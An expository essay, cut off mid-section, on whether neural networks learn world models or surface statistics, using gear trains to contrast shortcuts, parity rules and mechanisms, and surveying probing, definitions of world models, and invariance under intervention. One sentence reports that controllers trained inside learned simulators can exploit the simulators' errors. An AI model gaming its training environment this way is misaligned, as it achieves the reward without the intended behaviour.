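# World models and surface statistics: whether AI systems learn invariant, modular mechanisms

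## Predicting gears from contact and from past examples

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers often train it further afterwards. Researchers disagree about what a network learns from predicting tokens. One possibility is that it learns surface statistics, which are patterns in how observed items occur together, and uses them without representing what produces them. Another possibility is that it learns a world model, an internal representation of the state of some system and, in stronger senses of the term, of the rules by which that state changes.

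Much of the disagreement concerns mechanisms, the rules by which some parts of a system determine the behaviour of others. A mechanism is invariant over a given set of changes in conditions if it still holds when those changes occur. A system is modular if changing one of its mechanisms leaves the others working as before. A network that has learned such mechanisms should cope with situations its training data never covered, whereas one that has learned only correlations may fail there, even if it scores perfectly on familiar cases. Gears make the difference easy to see because their mechanism can be stated in one line.

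### The contact rule

Take two toothed wheels on fixed, parallel axles, with their teeth meshed. Matsumoto and Segerman (2022), in *A mathematical overview and some applications of gear design*, treat such a pair as two circles that roll against each other without slipping. When a circle of radius r turns through an angle θ, measured in radians, a point on its rim travels a distance rθ. If nothing slips, both rims travel the same distance in the same time. Dividing by that time turns the angles into speeds of rotation, written ω, so the product rω must have the same size for both wheels. The direction follows from the geometry. At the point of contact the two rims move together, and the axles lie on opposite sides of that point, so one wheel turns clockwise and the other anticlockwise. With clockwise counted as positive, this gives

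r₁ω₁ = −r₂ω₂

We can call this the contact rule. Meshing wheels also need the same number of teeth per unit length of rim, so a wheel's tooth count is proportional to its radius and can be used in place of it.

Now put several gears in a row, each touching only its neighbours. Engineers would call this a simple gear train; "open chain" will do here. For the second gear, ω₂ = −(r₁/r₂)ω₁. For the third, ω₃ = −(r₂/r₃)ω₂, and substituting the expression for ω₂ gives ω₃ = (r₁/r₃)ω₁. The radius of the middle gear has dropped out, since it appeared once above the line and once below. Each further gear adds one minus sign and one fraction, and the top of the new fraction cancels the bottom of the old one. A chain of n gears has n − 1 contacts, so

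ωₙ = (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ (r₁/rₙ) ω₁

Suppose the gears have 20, 40 and 10 teeth and a motor turns the first at 60 revolutions per minute (rpm) clockwise. The first gear carries 20 × 60 = 1,200 teeth past the contact every minute. The other two gears have to match that, so the 40-tooth gear turns at 30 rpm anticlockwise and the 10-tooth gear at 120 rpm clockwise. The formula gives the same answer for the last gear in one step: (−1)² × (20/10) × 60 = 120. Replacing the 40-tooth gear with a 15-tooth one speeds the middle gear up to 80 rpm, but the last gear still turns at 120 rpm clockwise.

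Things change when the chain bends round until its last gear touches its first. A ring of n gears has n contacts. Start at the first gear, apply the contact rule n times, and you arrive back where you began with every radius cancelled:

ω₁ = (−1)ⁿ ω₁

If n is even, the equation holds at any speed and the ring turns freely. If n is odd, it becomes ω₁ = −ω₁, which holds only when ω₁ is zero, so the ring locks. With three gears, for example, if the first turns clockwise, the second turns anticlockwise and the third clockwise, but the third would then have to push the first anticlockwise. Matsumoto and Segerman remark that graphic designers draw such locked rings surprisingly often to symbolize parts working together toward a shared goal. Someone who learned about gears from logos would therefore have a poor idea of which arrangements move.

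Ghrist and Ghrist (2026) state the general result in *Impossible by Degrees*. If each gear is drawn as a dot and each contact as a line, the gears can turn if and only if the drawing contains no loop with an odd number of lines. The argument about rings shows that an odd loop prevents turning. To prove the other half, we can call any one gear clockwise and give every other gear a direction by following a path of contacts to it, reversing direction at each contact. If every loop is even, any two paths to the same gear give it the same direction, because the two paths together make up closed loops and so have either both an odd number of contacts or both an even number. The gears' sizes don't matter, because every rim in the mesh moves at the same speed. For example, a square grid of gears coloured like a chessboard can turn, with the black gears going one way and the white gears the other.

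The contact rule covers only flat gears that mesh on their outer rims. A belt makes two wheels turn the same way, so a belt link in a chain needs a different sign. Schleimer and Segerman (2013), in *Triple gear*, describe three linked gears that do turn, because they do not lie in a plane.

### Two rules learned from examples

Another predictor could be trained only on open chains of three gears. Each record gives the directions of the first and last gears, and perhaps some sizes and colours. The two directions match in every record, so the predictor learns that the last gear turns the same way as the first. This "copying rule" always holds for three gears in a row, and it can be applied without any information about the middle gear.

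The training distribution is the range of cases from which the training examples come and how often each kind occurs. A case unlike those is out of distribution. The copying rule is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data for reasons that fail elsewhere. Real networks have learned shortcuts too. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions that learned to treat rulers as a sign of malignancy, because malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. Another system learned to play the video game Breakout with apparent skill, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle vertically by a few pixels, a change that would hardly affect a human player.

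With more varied examples, a learner could find a better method than copying, which is to count the gears. If the number is odd, the last gear turns the same way as the first, and if it is even, the last gear turns the opposite way. *Context congruence*, a study of how problem-solving methods spread between people, taught participants this method under the name "parity". It also taught some of them to point at each gear in turn and say "clockwise, anticlockwise", which is the contact rule without the speeds. The parity rule is the factor (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ in the chain formula, so it is always right on open chains.

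The table gives the direction of the last gear when a motor turns the first gear clockwise. In a ring, the "last" gear is the one that closes the loop by touching the first.

| Arrangement | Contact rule | Copying rule | Parity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open chain of three | clockwise | clockwise | clockwise |
| Open chain of four | anticlockwise | clockwise (wrong) | anticlockwise |
| Open chain of five | clockwise | clockwise | clockwise |
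| Ring of three | locked | clockwise (wrong) | clockwise (wrong) |
| Ring of four | anticlockwise | clockwise (wrong) | anticlockwise |
| Open chain of five, third gear lifted out | no motion | clockwise (wrong) | wrong on either count |

The copying rule gives the right answer for the five-gear chain, even though that chain is out of distribution for a predictor trained on three gears. A tester who tried only chains of five, seven and nine gears would conclude that the predictor generalises well. Success out of distribution helps distinguish between candidate rules only when they disagree on the case tested, so the tester needs some idea of what those rules are to choose a useful case.

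In the last row, the third gear is missing. The motor still turns the first two gears, but the fourth and fifth stand still. The contact rule predicts this without any change, because removing the third gear removes two contacts and the rule applies only to those that remain. The parity rule can't represent the gap. It predicts that the last gear turns anticlockwise if we count the four remaining gears, and clockwise if we count all five places.

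The parity rule does not fit neatly under either surface statistics or mechanisms. It holds for open chains of every length, including lengths that no training record contained, so it is much more than a memory of past cases. But it gives a definite, wrong answer for three gears in a ring, because it does not represent which gears touch. The number of gears is enough to settle the direction only when the gears form an open chain, and the rule includes no check for this. Saying only that the rule "generalises beyond the training data" is therefore too coarse, because it generalises to new lengths but not to new layouts.

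A learner who derived the rule from contact between gears knows why it works and can therefore work out that closing the chain will break it, whereas one who noticed the rule in examples has no reason to expect this. People seem able to move between reasoning from contact and applying a rule. Schwartz and Black (1996), in *Shuttling Between Depictive Models and Abstract Rules*, found that participants first imagined the gears turning, then drew a counting rule from what they had imagined, and went back to imagining when the rule failed.

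On long open chains, however, a system that has the mechanism can score worse than one that has only the parity rule. Suppose a reasoner applies the contact rule one gear at a time and slips at each contact with a probability of 1 per cent, independently. Two slips cancel, so the final direction is right whenever the number of slips is even. For m contacts, the probability of that is ½(1 + 0.98ᵐ), which is about 94 per cent for a chain of seven gears and about 57 per cent, close to chance, for a chain of 101. A reasoner who has only the parity rule, and can count, gets both chains right.

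That makes single errors hard to interpret. *Is Better Teacher Supervision Enough?* (2026), a paper on training models that handle both images and text, reproduces an answer in which a model correctly reversed the direction at the first contact of a three-gear chain but then gave the last gear the same direction as the middle one. That answer could come from a model with no grasp of contact or from one that has the rule but failed to apply it at the second contact.

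### What prediction rewards, and what records omit

If a language model has any of these rules, it learned them by being trained to predict the next token. Suppose the records are sentences, and one begins "Three gears stand in a row. The first turns clockwise. The last turns". The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the network so that the token that actually followed would receive a higher probability next time. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If that token is "clockwise", the error is 0.69 when the model gave it a probability of one half and 0.01 when the model gave it 99 per cent. Training repeats this process for each token in a large body of text.

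That measure doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its probability. On a body of text about three-gear chains, the copying rule, the parity rule and the contact rule all give "clockwise", so they get the same score. Which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to learn when several fit the data. Adding four-gear chains to the text would penalise copying, and adding rings of three would penalise parity. But rings would then no longer be out of distribution, which would make it harder to find out what the network has learned. A correct answer about a ring might come from the contact rule or from the parity rule with an exception for rings of three.

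More data of the same kind may not help either. In John Wentworth's *Gears vs Behavior* (2019), a closed gearbox has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Analysts collect hundreds of thousands of measurements of both and fit a statistical model that predicts the wheel from the crank very accurately. The model cannot contain information about the inside of the box, because a box with three gears and a box with five can behave identically. In the chain formula, the gears in between cancel, so measurements at the two ends cannot reveal their sizes. The direction of the output is slightly more informative, but Valentine's *Gears in understanding* (2017) points out that for a simple train in an opaque box, it shows little more than whether the number of gears is odd or even.

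Wentworth then adds a switch on top of the box that disconnects the gears. Nobody has ever flipped it, so the measurements include no data on its effect. A person who has looked inside the box can see what the switch does and predict that flipping it will stop the wheel, while the statistical model will still predict that the wheel turns.

The switch introduces the difference between observing a variable, which means recording the value it happens to take, and intervening on it, which means changing it from outside the system. Suppose one motor drives two separate chains of gears. In all the records, whenever the last gear of the left-hand chain turns, the last gear of the right-hand chain turns too, so observing one is an excellent way to predict the other. But if someone unhooks the left-hand chain from the motor, leaves the motor off, and spins that chain's last gear by hand, the right-hand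 chain does not move. The correlation in the records was real, but it came from the shared motor, which the intervention bypassed.

Economists met the same problem on a larger scale. Phillips found in almost a century of data that unemployment was low when inflation was high. In Wentworth's telling, this relationship broke down once central banks pursued higher inflation to keep unemployment down and people came to expect the inflation, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted the breakdown from models of how individual people form expectations and act on them.

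Patterns of dependence and independence in passive data can rule out some internal structures, though they usually leave several possible. In Wentworth's example, if the wheel's motion depends only on what the crank is doing now, and not on what it did a moment ago, then the box probably contains no sizeable flywheel connected to the wheel, since a flywheel would carry earlier motion forward.

The two rules also differ in how much one can learn from a failed prediction. Suppose the last gear of a four-gear chain turns clockwise when the contact rule predicts anticlockwise. Someone using that rule has a few possible causes to check, such as a hidden fifth gear or, as in one of Valentine's examples, a gear on a vertical track that slides upward instead of rotating. When the copying rule fails, one learns only that this chain was an exception.

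*Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (Li, 2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, gave the question its best-known wording for language models. Critics had already argued in 2020 and 2021, on philosophical and mathematical grounds, that a network trained to guess the next word cannot learn what words mean. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, researchers on language processing split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. By "surface statistics" Li meant a large collection of correlations that a network could learn without modelling what causes the text to turn out as it does. The alternative was a model of that causal process. The practical worry, which the copying rule illustrates, was that spurious correlations may cause trouble on out-of-distribution data. Li illustrated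 the two possibilities with an imagined crow outside a window that hears two friends call out their moves in the board game Othello. The crow never sees the board, but after many visits it begins to call out moves of its own, and they are nearly always legal. The calls alone don't show whether it has learned which moves tend to follow which or is somehow keeping track of the game. Then one of the friends finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position, and discovers that rearranging the seeds changes the crow's next call. Li and colleagues had run the corresponding experiment on a small network trained on Othello transcripts.

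## What counts as a world model

The birdseed in Li's story recorded the position on the Othello board but not the rules of the game, so nobody could learn from it why a move turns some discs over. Some researchers would call such a record a world model, while others would require much more. *WorldFoundry* (2026), a paper on neural networks that generate simulated worlds, calls the lack of a precise, shared definition of "world model" a fundamental obstacle to progress in its field. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), the phrase "often names an ambition more than a well-specified object".

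### State, simulation and mechanism

In the weakest sense, a world model represents a system's state, meaning the facts that suffice to determine what the system can do next. For a gear train, those facts include which gears touch, how large they are and how fast the motor turns the first one, but not the gears' colours. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point with a drawer. A system that has to decide whether the drawer will open can ignore its texture but must keep track of the possibility that a latch is holding it shut. Which facts belong in the state therefore depends on the questions someone wants to answer with it.

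In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward, a world model is usually a simulator. It predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) writes this as

s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is a next state drawn from the probabilities the model assigns. Feeding each predicted state back into the model produces a simulated sequence of future states.

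David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularized this use of the term with *World Models* (2018). *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) describes their method for a car-racing game. They first recorded 10,000 random runs. One network learned to compress each video frame into a short list of numbers, z. Another learned to predict the next list from the current one, the action and a memory h of earlier steps, written P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ). A very small controller then learned to drive using both networks. For a scene from the video game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the learned simulator and then moved it to the real game. A controller trained this way can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts. The term has since widened, and *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) notes that "world simulator"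 now informally covers programs that generate 3D scenes, videos or playable games.

A simulator doesn't have to contain the mechanisms of the system it simulates. The statistical model of Wentworth's closed gearbox simulates it well as long as the only action is turning the crank, but fails when someone flips the switch. In the strongest of the three senses, a world model is causal or mechanistic, and also represents the rules by which parts of the system determine one another, such as the contact rule for gears.

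In *Language Models as World Models* (2024), the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree. He grades models by which questions they let a user answer and how much work they leave to the user. He compares three models of the solar system. A map shows how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury, but not where either planet will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, can show when the next eclipse will occur, but its orbits are built in, so a user would have to rebuild it to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places. A simulation that computes the forces between all the bodies can answer that question too, though it needs far more computation and more setup.

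| Kind of model | For a gear train | A question it answers | A question it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | a diagram with an arrow on each gear | Which way is the third gear turning? | When will two painted teeth next line up? |
| Orrery | a working copy of one train, with a crank | When will two painted teeth next line up? | What if the third gear also touched the first? |
| Simulation | a program that applies the contact rule to any layout | What if the third gear also touched the first? | What if a tooth broke off? |

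An orrery is a gear train, so the contact rule holds inside it. Its gear ratios reproduce the planets' periods, but nothing in it corresponds to gravity. A neural network could likewise work by reliable mechanisms of its own without containing the mechanisms of the thing it models.

In 2024, Andreas wrote that language models generating ordinary text fall somewhere between maps and orreries. He thought they might be starting to answer harder questions when given tools or allowed to write out intermediate steps.

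### A definition that experiments can test

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, deliberately use the state sense. They ask whether a network represents the current state of some world and leave the effects of actions to later work. They examine the network's internal activity instead of its score on a task, following older research on minds and brains, such as the discovery of cells in the rat hippocampus that support navigation. They see the common element as a function from neural activity to some aspect of the real world.

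Suppose we apply their definition to a small network that takes in descriptions of open gear chains. Each description gives the number of gears and the direction of the first, and the network predicts the words that follow. The definition needs these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the gear example |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | gear chains |
| α | the observation function, which turns the world into input | someone writes a description of a chain |
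| X | the input | the description |
| f₁ | the first part of the network's computation | the layers up to some chosen point |
| Z | the internal activity at that point | a long list of numbers |
| f₂ | the rest of the computation | the remaining layers |
| Y | the output | a probability for each possible next word |
| M | the candidate world model | the direction of the last gear |
| φ₁ | the modelling function, from the world to M | someone looks at the chain and notes that direction |
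| g | a simple map from the activity to M | a weighted sum of the numbers in Z |

There are now two routes from a gear chain to the direction of its last gear. One is to look at the chain. The other is to write the description, run the first part of the network on it, and apply g to the resulting activity. The network contains the world model M if both routes lead to the same answer:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

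The right-hand side means "apply α, then f₁, then g". The two sides are rarely exactly equal in real networks, so they need only agree closely.

The function g has to be simple. If it could be any function, a researcher could pick one arbitrarily, call its output the model, and the equation would hold by definition. A complicated g might also do the computation about gears itself, so its success would reveal little about the network. Li and colleagues therefore require researchers to choose a class of simple functions in advance, most often linear ones. The modelling function φ₁ has to be simple too, which for a messy real world may just mean that a person can understand it.

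To look for g, researchers train a probe, a simple predictor that reads a chosen fact off a network's internal activity. They leave the network unchanged, train the probe on cases where they know the fact, and test it on new cases. Andreas describes probes on language models from around 2019 that processed stories about pouring and mixing coloured liquids. The probes recovered the full state of about 75 per cent of the beakers, compared with 63 per cent for assuming that nothing ever changes. Some of that gain may come from remembering which words appeared together, since a beaker that was the object of the verb "empty" is often still empty. But none of the word-level rules his group tried did quite as well as the probe.

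Li and colleagues require three conditions beyond a successful probe, to exclude trivial cases. A world model is **learned** only if no function as simple as the probe could have read it directly from the input. For example, if a description listed the direction of every gear, a linear function of the words would give the last gear's direction, so finding that direction inside the network would not show that the network had learned a world model.

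Our descriptions pass this condition, which takes only a few lines to prove. Consider chains of three or four gears. A linear function of the words adds a number a for the direction word to a number b for the number word, and we can take a positive total to mean that the last gear turns clockwise. The parity rule then requires

a(clockwise) + b(three) > 0 and a(anticlockwise) + b(four) > 0

a(clockwise) + b(four) < 0 and a(anticlockwise) + b(three) < 0

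The two sums in the first line add up to a positive total, and the two in the second line add up to a negative one. But both totals contain the same four numbers, so no choice of numbers can work. If a linear probe succeeds on the network's activity, the network has combined the two words in a way that no linear function of the input could. Training may not be the reason, because a layer with random weights can mix two words enough for a linear probe to succeed. Li and colleagues suggest running the same probe on a random function as a control.

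A world model is **emergent** if no simple function could read it from the output either. A network that must name the direction of the last gear has to compute that direction, so finding it inside the network is no surprise. But if the network only has to say whether a gear train turns or locks, and a probe can still read each gear's direction, the world model is emergent, because the answer "turns" fits either direction. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

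The **causal** condition is that the model affects what the network does. A probe might find the last gear's direction in a part of the activity that the rest of the computation doesn't use. To check, researchers change the activity so that the probe's reading flips from clockwise to anticlockwise, and see whether the network's next words change to match. Rearranging the birdseed was a test of this kind. If M alone determines the whole output, Li and colleagues call the model causally complete, which they expect only in networks trained on small artificial tasks. The weaker version of the condition requires M to determine only some varying aspect of the output, such as which direction the text goes on to mention.

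"Causal" here means that the representation affects the network's output. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* uses the word for a model that represents causes in the world. A network with only the parity rule could meet all of Li and colleagues' conditions without representing contact, which causes the motion.

Finally, a model may be local, meaning it works for only some possible worlds. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

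Probes have limits however we define a world model. The researcher chooses what to look for, and the network may use different categories. Andreas gives the example of a network that represents "is the chief executive of" in one way for American companies and in another way for the rest. A single probe for both would do badly even though the network contained the information. Sometimes a probe also recovers a fact that the model's own answer gets wrong, and sometimes the reverse happens. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a philosophy paper, discusses conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief, including that it fits with related states, occurs across different domains and helps to generate the output. A single probe on a single topic can't show that a state meets all of these conditions.

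### Three hard cases

A program could store every possible sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe (fewer than a million) and the board that results from each. It would predict every board perfectly, so a definition based only on right answers would count it as having a model of the game. Li and colleagues find that unhelpful, which is one reason they look inside the system.

But examining internal activity does not automatically exclude the table. Suppose the table has one switch for each stored sequence, with exactly one switch on at a time. A linear function can assign the right board to every switch, so a perfect g exists. Testing the probe on new cases does exclude the table, because its entries have nothing in common and a probe trained on half of the switches learns nothing about the other half. If a network kept track of the squares, the probe could read boards that were not in its training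 data.

No network's model of a tic-tac-toe board could meet the "learned" condition, whatever the network did internally, because a linear function can compute the board from the input moves. A mark stays where the player put it, so a square contains a cross if and only if one of the first player's moves named that square, which a simple sum over the moves can determine. Othello suits these experiments better because later moves turn over discs that are already on the board.

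Li and colleagues point out that counts of how often each pair of words occurs close together in a large body of text already contain a rough linear model of many aspects of the world, including geography. For example, writers tend to mention neighbouring places together, so the counts for two nearby cities resemble each other. Simple linear summaries of these counts closely approximate GloVe, a well-known method for representing words as lists of numbers. So when Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2023 that linear probes could read locations and dates from the activity of language models, this did not yet show that the models had learned a map in the required sense.

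The raw counts contain so many numbers per word that some linear function of them will fit almost anything, so finding a map in them is weak evidence of a state model. But the map also appears in a heavily compressed version that keeps only the few directions along which the counts vary most. The compressed counts are surface statistics and also contain a state model of geography, so both descriptions can be true of the same data.

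A series of measurements can also reveal more about a system than a single measurement does. One photograph of a gear doesn't show how fast it turns, but two in quick succession do, provided it turns slowly enough. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens generalises this. If n numbers describe the state of a smoothly changing system, then 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are usually enough to reconstruct an equivalent of the whole state. A network that receives such readings already has the state in its input, so finding that state inside the network would be less significant than it seems.

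The sentiment neuron is a very small world model. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose activity predicted whether a review was positive or negative better than any earlier method. As Li and colleagues describe it, the world here includes the reviewers and their emotions, M is the writer's sentiment, and g reads one neuron. The model is emergent because the network was trained to predict characters, not sentiment. It is also causal, because fixing the neuron at zero made the network write negative text and fixing it at one made it write positive text. A later paper questioned how much the neuron contributes to prediction, but its results were unclear.

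The model counts as *learned* only if the neuron does something that a weighted count of input words such as "awful" and "delighted" can't, since such a count already predicts sentiment fairly well. Even then, the neuron holds only one number about a reviewer and doesn't represent how the reviewer's mood arose or what might change it. Anyone who thinks this is too little to count as a "world model" wants a stronger definition.

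### Definitions that ask for more structure

One stronger standard comes from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, where users call a model "gears-level" if its parts tightly constrain one another. Valentine's *Gears in understanding* gives three tests: how much you could infer if the model turned out to be wrong, how incoherent it is to imagine that the model is right but one variable has a different value, and whether you could work out a forgotten variable from the others. A visible chain of gears does well on all three. The third gear can't reverse while its neighbours keep turning as before, and anyone who forgets its direction can work it out from the second. By contrast, a pupil who carries the 1 in addition only because a teacher said so can easily imagine the rule being different, and can't reconstruct it after forgetting it.

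These tests measure how tightly a model's parts determine one another, which Valentine deliberately distinguishes from accuracy. Someone who believes that touching gears turn the same way can infer the direction of every gear in an open chain from any one of them, so their model does well on the tests even though it is wrong. Wentworth's *Gears vs Behavior* ties models more closely to the system they describe by requiring a gears-level model to make predictions about the system's insides that could prove false even if the model got all the outward behaviour right.

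Andreas discusses an editing experiment that shows how a language model can do badly on the second of Valentine's tests. Researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it treated Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple. The model's representation of Google did not change to match. Andreas compares this to cutting a piece out of a map, pasting it somewhere else and expecting the rest of the map to adjust.

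Philosophers have reached similar conclusions by asking what understanding is. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that a system understands a property of a target if it meets four conditions. First, the system contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target. Second, the model tracks the property without memorising it. Third, stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the model's terms to the target. Fourth, the system itself can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

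Freeborn treats the lookup table as the extreme case of memorising. Let L(D) be the length of the shortest plain list of the data, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. The hypothesis compresses the data only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

A table of gear chains grows with every new length, while the parity rule stays the same size. But the copying rule from the previous section also compresses records of three-gear chains perfectly, and Freeborn accepts that shortcuts can compress. He therefore adds the test that the system's predictions should stay correct when someone changes features irrelevant to the property, such as the gears' colours or names.

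Freeborn's last condition affects how to interpret probing results. A probe that a researcher trains afterwards is evidence that the information is present, but the system can't use the probe, so the probe's success doesn't count as the system's own ability. This condition is not always easy to apply. In one of his examples, a network learns a formula whose zero points form a ring-shaped surface, and the surface it reproduces also has one hole. The network needs a separate program to work out that there is one hole. Freeborn includes that program in the system, but a footnote calls its first step a tool of the human investigator. Without the program, the network has a surface with a hole but can't derive that fact.

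Freeborn mostly requires the model to preserve the target's structure, and mentions but doesn't develop a causal version that would have to predict the results of interventions. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, focus on mechanisms. Their "mechanistic world model" has four parts, which a gear train can illustrate. The first is the types of variable, such as speed and radius, and the second is the variables of the particular system, such as the speed of gear A. The third is a library of reusable mechanisms, here the contact rule, which takes one gear's speed and two radii and returns the other gear's speed. The fourth is the bindings, which specify where each mechanism applies, here to gears A and B, to B and C, and so on.

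A mechanistic world model consists of reusable rules and bindings that specify which objects each rule applies to, whereas an ordinary simulator computes the next state with one large function. For example, gears arranged in a chain and gears arranged in a ring follow the same contact rule with different bindings. Removing a gear deletes two bindings but doesn't change the rule. To learn such a model, a system would minimise its prediction errors while favouring a small library of mechanisms that it can reuse across many settings. Posner and colleagues find that existing systems have some of these ingredients, but none has them all.

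### Which disputes a definition settles

Some disagreements disappear once people say which sense of "world model" they mean. After researchers found timelines and maps in language models, people debated online whether a map is really a model. That question is mostly resolved by saying that a map is a model of a state but not a simulator. Marcus says in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that language models are meant to work without the explicit world models of classical software, such as a video game's record of where each character is and what it carries. That can be true even if a probe finds board positions in a network, because no programmer set aside a place for those positions. A network like Ha and Schmidhuber's is a world model in the reinforcement-learning sense, but Li and colleagues note that it does not necessarily contain a world model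 in their sense.

Marcus's title also alleges a widespread failure to form robust models, which is a factual claim. Testing it for any given network means finding out which states the network represents, over what range of cases, and how much of its behaviour depends on them. The answer may well be mixed. Li and colleagues say that an approximate fit to their definition is evidence for a world model that explains only part of what a network does, with narrow rules of thumb possibly explaining the rest. Mitchell raises another open question in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Maps and orreries are tools for a user who can read them, and nobody understands well what acts as the user inside a brain or a network.

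It is also unclear whether larger networks and more data will produce mechanistic models without special design. Posner and colleagues doubt that scaling is the most direct route but leave the question open.

The hardest disagreement to resolve is about which changes a model must handle to count as a world model. Freeborn says that this choice depends on one's interests. A network with the parity rule qualifies if the changes are limited to new colours, new names and longer open chains, but not if they include rings.

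## Invariance: what stays the same when conditions change

Calling a relation invariant is incomplete without specifying the changes under which it holds. The parity rule holds under changes in the colours, sizes and number of gears in an open chain, but not when the chain is closed into a ring. The contact rule holds under all these changes, including closing the chain, but not when two meshing gears are replaced with wheels joined by a belt. One relation is more invariant than another if it holds under every change that the other does and at least one more. Two relations can't be ranked this way if each holds under a change that breaks the other.

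### Autonomy and intervention

In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo called this property "autonomy", a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. He imagined someone testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed at each position of the accelerator. The curve might be accurate enough to drive by, but a newcomer would learn nothing from it about how cars work, and it could stop holding if any part of the car changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold, because they describe how particular parts behave whatever happens in the others.

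Haavelmo also proposed a measure of autonomy. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of the structures that the system might realistically have. In a chain of three gears, each of the two contacts can be intact or broken, which gives four structures. If we count them equally, the relation between the speeds of the first and second gears holds in two of the four, and the relation between the speeds of the first and third gears holds in one.

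He called a relation "confluent" if it results from combining others, as the relation between the first and third gears does. A confluent relation can be more autonomous than those it comes from, although he wrote that it never is. Swapping the middle gear for one of a different size changes both ratios between neighbouring gears but, as the chain formula shows, not the ratio between the first and third. Which relation is more autonomous depends on whether people are more likely to swap gears or to lift them out.

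A relation can also look constant because nothing has yet happened to break it, as in the records of Wentworth's gearbox, where nobody had ever flipped the switch. Haavelmo distinguished this persistence in the records from autonomy, which concerns whether a relation would hold under changes that could happen. He concluded that finding autonomous relations requires factual knowledge of what might change, since mathematics alone can't distinguish an original system of equations from one derived from it.

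Philosophers of science faced a similar problem in asking why some true generalisations explain things and others don't. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) gives the example that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes. This would remain true if Mars were somewhere else or the air pressure in Paris changed. Every generalisation survives some changes in unrelated conditions, so surviving them is poor evidence of a causal connection. Woodward's test is to change something the generalisation mentions, such as which coins are in the pocket. The generalisation about dimes fails this test because putting a penny in the pocket doesn't turn it into a dime.

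The change has to be an intervention, which Woodward defines strictly. An intervention on X must fully account for the change in X, affect Y only through X, and not coincide with other causes of Y. Suppose doctors are testing a drug. The recovery rate won't show the drug's effect if they give it to the healthier patients, because receiving the drug then coincides with another cause of recovery. It also won't show the effect if patients recover because they know they are getting the drug and feel hopeful, because giving the drug then affects recovery other than through the drug itself.

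Woodward's example of a correlation that fails the test is the one between barometer readings and storms. The reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. If someone nails the needle in place at positions picked by a random number generator, the readings no longer match the storms. The definition of an intervention uses causal terms, so it can't reduce causation to something simpler. Woodward argues that the definition isn't viciously circular, because it refers to causal relations other than the one between X and Y.

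The copying rule, "the last gear turns the same way as the first", passes this test in an open chain of three gears, because reversing the first gear reverses the last. The rule is therefore invariant under interventions on the first gear and describes a causal relation, though it stops holding when someone adds a fourth gear. Woodward requires a generalisation to survive only some interventions, and he treats invariance as a matter of degree. A shortcut can thus rest on a real causal relation that holds over a narrow range. It can also rest on a correlation produced by a common cause, as with the barometer, when someone predicts one chain of gears from another that happens to share its motor.

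### Nozick's objective facts

In *Invariances* (2001), Robert Nozick used invariance to explain what makes a fact objective. In his view, an objective fact stays the same under all admissible transformations, such as a change of observer or of measuring scale. Water freezes at 32 degrees on the Fahrenheit scale and 0 on the Celsius scale, so the number depends partly on the scale.

Nozick's main example came from special relativity. Suppose an observer at rest beside a clock measures 4 seconds between two ticks. An observer moving past at 60 per cent of the speed of light measures 5 seconds between the same ticks, and a distance of 3 light-seconds. The observers disagree about both time and distance, but the square of the time minus the square of the distance is 16 for both, since 4² − 0² = 5² − 3². Nozick considered this combined interval more objective than either the time or the distance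 alone.

Colin McGinn, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, objected that times and distances in relativity depend on a frame of reference but not on anyone's mind. Nozick had also observed that a bottle keeps its shape and colour when we rotate or move it. McGinn pointed out that we could instead dent or paint the bottle without moving it. Its position would then stay the same, but nobody would conclude that its shape had become subjective.

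McGinn's objection is convincing against defining objectivity as invariance, but weaker against the idea that invariance helps people find rules that work in new conditions. A bottle's shape and position can be equally real even if one is a better guide to what will happen when we move the bottle.

### Looking for invariance in data

If causal relations stay the same when other parts of a system change, relations that stay the same may be causal. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) builds a statistical method on this idea. The method needs measurements of the same variables under several sets of conditions, called environments.

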